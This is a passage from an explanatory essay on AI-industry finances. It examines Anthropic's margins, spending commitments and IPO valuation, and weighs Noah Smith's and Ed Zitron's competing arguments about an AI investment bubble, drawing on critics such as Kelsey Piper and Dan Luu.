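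The adjusted margin excludes the donation costs and the shares that Anthropic gives its staff as pay. By that measure, the company made a profit of about $2.2 billion in the second quarter and $2.6 billion in the third. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so it kept less than 10 cents of each extra dollar as profit. Even that figure is generous, because paying staff in shares is a real cost to the other shareholders.

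Competition explains only part of the fall in Anthropic's margin. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, as the Airline Scenario would predict. But Nolan reported that the margin fell largely because Anthropic had to buy expensive computing at short notice. For the moment, the owners of scarce chips were gaining more than customers were saving by bargaining for lower prices.

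Anthropic expects to replace that computing with cheaper long-term capacity, but it has had to commit to heavy spending to get it. Its future spending commitments total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

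In August 2026 Slok warned that AI profits were "funded by investors rather than earned from customers" (Rogelberg, *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense*, 2026). Anthropic's customers already cover nearly all of its operating costs, so the warning applies better to its future bills. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares in November (Global Rift, *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem*, 2026). Together those sums would cover about a quarter of the $895 billion.

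Investors were not put off. At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion, while in August 2025 Smith had found that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were together worth less than $1 trillion. The share prices he once used as evidence of competition now suggest that investors expect at least one AI company to make very large profits. At 30 times annual profit, roughly the ratio for large American companies when Smith wrote, that value would require:

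$1,760 billion ÷ 30 = about $59 billion of profit a year.

Anthropic's adjusted profit in the third quarter was equivalent to about $10 billion a year.

The economist Dean Baker doubts that it can close the gap. In *Welcome to Anthropic's IPO* (2026), he argued that cheaper AI, including Chinese models, will be good enough for most people and businesses. Azhar responded to this kind of criticism in *What Anthropic is really listing* (2026), arguing that Anthropic is selling more than a product whose price keeps falling. He wrote that its models could produce software and scientific discoveries, and that such intangible assets account for most of the value of large American companies. Azhar may be right about how much AI can create, but the Airline Scenario already assumes that it creates a lot. He would also need to show that Anthropic's rivals cannot sell the same thing for less.

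Anthropic's ability to meet its $895 billion in commitments depends heavily on how fast its revenue grows. If revenue rose by 47% in each of the next four quarters, it would reach about $79 billion a quarter, and the commitments would equal less than three years of sales at that rate. If growth slowed to 10% a quarter, revenue would reach $25 billion a quarter, and the commitments would equal about nine years of sales.

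## How did Smith answer Zitron and other sceptics?

Smith's Railroad and Airline Scenarios both assume that AI is useful, which many sceptics did not accept. One of the best known was Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At and thought AI did far too little to justify its cost.

Smith was answering a type of argument that Zitron and many others made, but he did not name Zitron when he set out the sceptics' case in December 2025. The two do not seem to have debated each other in public.

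Smith and Zitron agreed on more than their tone suggested. Both feared a bust and relied on Kedrosky's and Dutta's figures for the size of the boom, but they disagreed about whether the technology was any good.

### Zitron's case in 2025

In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, posted on 21 July 2025, Zitron compared what the big technology companies were spending with what they earned from AI. He took his figures from the companies' plans, court documents and outside estimates.

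| Company | Capex, 2025 | AI revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion | $13 billion |
| Amazon | $105 billion | $5 billion |
| Google | $75 billion | up to $7.7 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $2–3 billion |
| Total | $332 billion | up to $28.7 billion |

About $10 billion of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI, which paid little more than it cost Microsoft to run the computers.

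Setting one year's spending against one year's revenue makes the gap look too wide, because a data centre can earn money for years. If everything the companies bought lasted six years, a typical life for servers, the cost would be:

$332 billion ÷ 6 = about $55 billion a year.

That is still almost twice the revenue, before counting electricity and staff. Some of the capex had nothing to do with AI, and Zitron left out anything AI added to older businesses such as advertising. But he was right that revenue still had to grow a lot.

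Zitron also argued that the companies selling AI lost money on it. Anthropic was on course to lose $3 billion in 2025 on $4 billion of revenue. His favourite example was Cursor, a programming tool with $500 million in annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12). Cursor charged many programmers a flat $20 a month but had to pay Anthropic and others for the models they used. In June 2025, soon after Anthropic introduced new charges for large customers, Cursor sharply limited what subscribers got for their money. Zitron concluded that Cursor had grown by selling its product at a massive loss.

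Finally, Zitron thought few people had a serious use for AI. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users but only 15.5 million subscribers, about 3% of that number. He conceded that people liked and paid for some coding and search products, but he would not call the companies behind them real businesses until one made a profit.

Smith shared the worry about revenue. In December he noted that many observers doubted AI companies could earn enough by 2030 to repay their debts, and he thought a bust of the Railroad kind "at least fairly likely". He said much less about whether AI companies charged enough to cover their running costs. He flatly rejected the idea that people had little use for AI.

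Smith and Zitron also expected a bust to spread in different ways. In *AI Is A Money Trap*, published in August 2025, Zitron feared that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips, causing share prices to fall, growth to slow and pension funds to lose money. Smith worried most about private credit. Zitron saw some danger there too, but thought loans to smaller data centre companies mattered far less than spending by the four large companies.

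Zitron added that a government could not bail the industry out, because the tech giants already had plenty of cash. His point is good if the trouble starts with falling demand. A government can lend to a bank that is short of money, as the United States did in 2008, but it cannot easily persuade Microsoft to buy chips it does not need. In the crisis Smith feared, banks and insurers would lose money on bad loans, so a rescue could help more.

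### The Virtual Reality Scenario

Smith named his version of the sceptics' argument after virtual reality. Meta spent $77 billion on the metaverse, its virtual reality world, but hardly anybody wanted the technology outside gaming and a few kinds of entertainment, however good the headsets became. In this argument, AI would also fail to win many users if it made too many mistakes or stopped improving.

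Smith thought this would not happen, because people who try AI generally keep using it. "Humans just know when a technology works," he wrote.

Smith also didn't worry much about whether progress had stalled. He accepted what he took to be the industry's view, that training models on ever more data no longer improved them much. But he thought developers could still improve a model by having it think for longer before it answered, and that they had barely begun to build useful products with the models they already had.

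The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (The Argument, 2026) that by almost every measure, AI had improved much faster from 2024 to 2026 than in the two years before.

Smith's evidence on adoption was weaker than he made it sound. He wrote that 40% of people had been using AI at work a year earlier, citing a 2024 paper by Bick and colleagues that he appears to have misread. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 and found that about 39% used generative AI at home or at work. Among employed respondents, 28% used it for work. That is still very fast adoption for a technology most people had first heard of less than two years before, but these figures do not measure how much users gained from it.

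Smith quoted Bloomberg on two studies which suggested that companies using AI might not be gaining much from it. In the better known one, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 95% of organisations had seen no return on their AI projects. They had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. The sample was small and not random. Many of the projects were also new, so some might have paid off later.

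The same researchers found that employees at more than 90% of the companies used their own chatbots for work, often without official approval. This fits Smith's view that people can recognize a useful tool. It also explains how AI can be popular while companies see no return. If an accountant uses a chatbot to finish a report an hour early and goes home, she is better off, but her employer's profits stay the same.

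The other study was about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but is of little use to the person who receives it. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp surveyed 1,150 American office workers, and 40% said they had received some in the past month. They reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each case.

Workslop is a problem for Smith's argument because the person who uses AI may not be the one who has to fix its mistakes. Suppose a manager saves one hour by having a chatbot write a proposal, and a colleague spends two hours correcting it. The manager will happily use the chatbot again, although the company has lost an hour. However, the researchers asked people about bad AI work and did not measure how much time good AI work had saved, so their survey does not show whether companies lose or gain overall.

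### Can a popular product lose money?

Even if AI benefits everyone who uses it, that does not answer Zitron's point about cost. In the Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (2025), the interviewer told Zitron about using ChatGPT to work out whether a newly married couple should file their taxes jointly or separately. Tax software could not easily answer the question, and a professional would have charged too much. ChatGPT was useful here, but OpenAI makes money only if it can charge such users, or advertisers, more than the answers cost.

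Zitron's figures for ChatGPT show how OpenAI could lose money on a product that half a billion people use every week. If each of its 15.5 million subscribers paid $20 a month, OpenAI would receive $310 million a month. If each of the other 484.5 million users cost OpenAI just $1 a month, it would spend $484.5 million on them. The $1 is only an assumption, and OpenAI has other customers, but the number of users alone can't show whether the company is profitable.

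The usual reply was that AI was getting cheaper to run. Zitron objected that people were confusing the price developers charged with what they paid for computing, since a company can cut its prices while its costs stay the same. He was right about that distinction, but Piper reported that using a model as good as GPT-4 had become about 1,000 times cheaper since GPT-4 was released in 2023. Selling at a loss can't easily explain a fall that large.

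Bills may not fall even if each answer gets cheaper, because customers may ask for more answers or want a better model. The Argument described Epoch AI's attempt to work out whether OpenAI had made money on GPT-5 over the model's whole life. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI earned more from customers than it spent serving them, but not enough to recover the cost of developing the model before a newer one replaced it.

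This result counts against Zitron's claim that AI companies lose money every time somebody uses their products, and it supports Smith's Airline Scenario. OpenAI might have made a profit if it could have sold GPT-5 for another year or two, but its rivals would have taken its customers.

Piper also criticised Zitron for judging ChatGPT's subscriptions by their heaviest users. He had found people on a $200-a-month plan who used $1,000 to $2,000 of computing in a week. She compared them to the hungriest guests at an all-you-can-eat restaurant, who may cost it money while the typical guest is profitable. Suppose 100 people pay $200 each. If 95 of them cost $50 to serve and five cost $2,000, the company makes:

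$20,000 − $4,750 − $10,000 = $5,250.

With 10 heavy users instead of five, it would lose $4,500. Zitron's examples therefore show that a subscription business could lose money, but he would need to know how many heavy users it has to tell whether it does.

Smith gave a better answer in April 2026, when he pointed to businesses that were paying a lot for coding agents. A company that pays for AI month after month presumably thinks it is worth the price. Piper roughly estimated how large that market could be. About 1.9 million Americans worked as software engineers and testers in 2024, and at the engineers' median pay of $130,000 their salaries came to around $250 billion. She thought that AI was making them more productive, but that coding alone would probably not justify all the planned data centres unless AI kept improving.

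### Who would lose in a crash?

Smith named some of the critics he disagreed with. In the Noahpinion post *I love AI. Why doesn't everyone?*, he argued against Aaron Regunberg, who had written in The New Republic that an AI crash would hurt ordinary people but not the rich people behind the bubble. Regunberg cited an estimate by Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, that a crash could destroy $20 trillion of American household wealth.

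Smith called this absurd because Gopinath was writing about shares, and the rich own almost all of them. He argued that people who build AI companies hold most of their wealth in those companies, so a crash would wipe them out. He said ordinary Americans would "get hurt a bit" but hold most of their wealth in their homes. He added that wealth inequality had fallen after technology shares crashed in 2022.

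He was right that the rich would lose the most money, but others might suffer more. If share prices halve, a founder with $1 billion of shares loses $500 million but still has $500 million. A retired couple with a $300,000 house and $200,000 of shares lose only $100,000, but they may have to go back to work.

The fall in inequality in 2022 does not support Smith's argument much either. Inequality falls whenever the rich lose a larger share of their wealth than everyone else, even if everyone becomes poorer.

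In other posts, Smith also makes ordinary people's losses sound much worse. In October 2025 he warned that a bust could hurt "Americans' employment prospects and stock portfolios", and he had already described how failing loans could cause a wider financial crisis. He later warned on Noahpinion that data centre bans would hurt jobs and retirement savings. A crash would do the same, because it would stop much of the same construction and bring down the same shares, and even people who own no shares could lose their jobs.

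Zitron's view was closer to those warnings from Smith than to Smith's reply to Regunberg. Zitron had written in July 2025 that many people would "see their retirements wrecked" because seven technology companies made up about 35% of the value of the American stock market.

### Zitron's record

Zitron has kept predicting a collapse, but Piper found that his reasons had changed. In 2024 and 2025 he mostly argued that businesses were not using AI and that it would not get much better. By April 2026 he put more weight on the possibility that AI companies were lying about their sales. He suspected OpenAI of counting free usage as revenue, though he admitted he had no proof. He also could not see how Anthropic's revenue had risen from $700 million a month in December 2025 to at least $2.3 billion in April.

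Piper thought this was a way of avoiding the evidence. Once Zitron had decided the revenue was false, he could dismiss any investment plan that depended on it. She also noticed that he criticised companies both for building too many data centres and for failing to build the ones they had promised. If many of the data centres never open, the companies are less likely to end up with too many.

Anthropic's accounts show average revenue of about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the figure Zitron had found hard to believe. In August 2025 he had also written that nobody would buy Anthropic at $170 billion, so it would have to go public and let the market set its value. It ended its first day of trading worth about ten times that amount.

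Dan Luu, a programmer who had previously checked the forecasts of well-known futurists, reviewed Zitron's in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). He had ChatGPT list predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then looked at the original posts. He left out predictions that were untestable or almost certain to come true. For example, he did not count Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, because a company that loses money has few other choices.

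Luu found that Zitron was generally wrong and that his reasoning was wrong too. In November 2024 Zitron had called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025, Google's parent company grew by 15% and Microsoft by 17%. All three grew faster in the first half of 2026. Zitron had also said that Google's boss deserved to lose his job for forecasting that its Gemini chatbot would have 500 million users, but it reached 750 million.

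Zitron also misjudged Cursor. He wrote in August 2025 that the company was not worth $10 billion and would have to find a buyer or shut down. It found a buyer, but for $60 billion. Zitron himself had said that a sale above $10 billion would be a sign of success, though the price does not show that Cursor was profitable.

Luu also accused Zitron of using numbers carelessly, and the *Hater's Guide* contains an example. To show how cheaply Amazon had built its cloud business, Zitron gave a deliberately high estimate of its cost, $67.6 billion over ten years. He wrote that this was less than a fifteenth of the $105 billion Amazon planned to spend in 2025, but it is nearly two-thirds. He seems to have used the figure for one year instead of the ten-year total.

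Luu's review has limits. ChatGPT may have missed some of Zitron's better predictions, and Luu thought his own post almost certainly contained errors. He was also much more interested in what AI can do than in which companies make money from it, and a forecaster who is wrong about Gemini can still be right that investors are paying too much for data centres.

Zitron's argument in *The AI Industry Is Losing* (Where's Your Ed At) is closer to that second question. He writes that unless the spending brings in at least $2 trillion of new revenue by 2030, effectively all of it will have gone to prop up OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's chatbots. This goes too far, because data centres that brought in $1.5 trillion would not be worthless. But their owners might still be unable to repay their debts, as Smith had warned.
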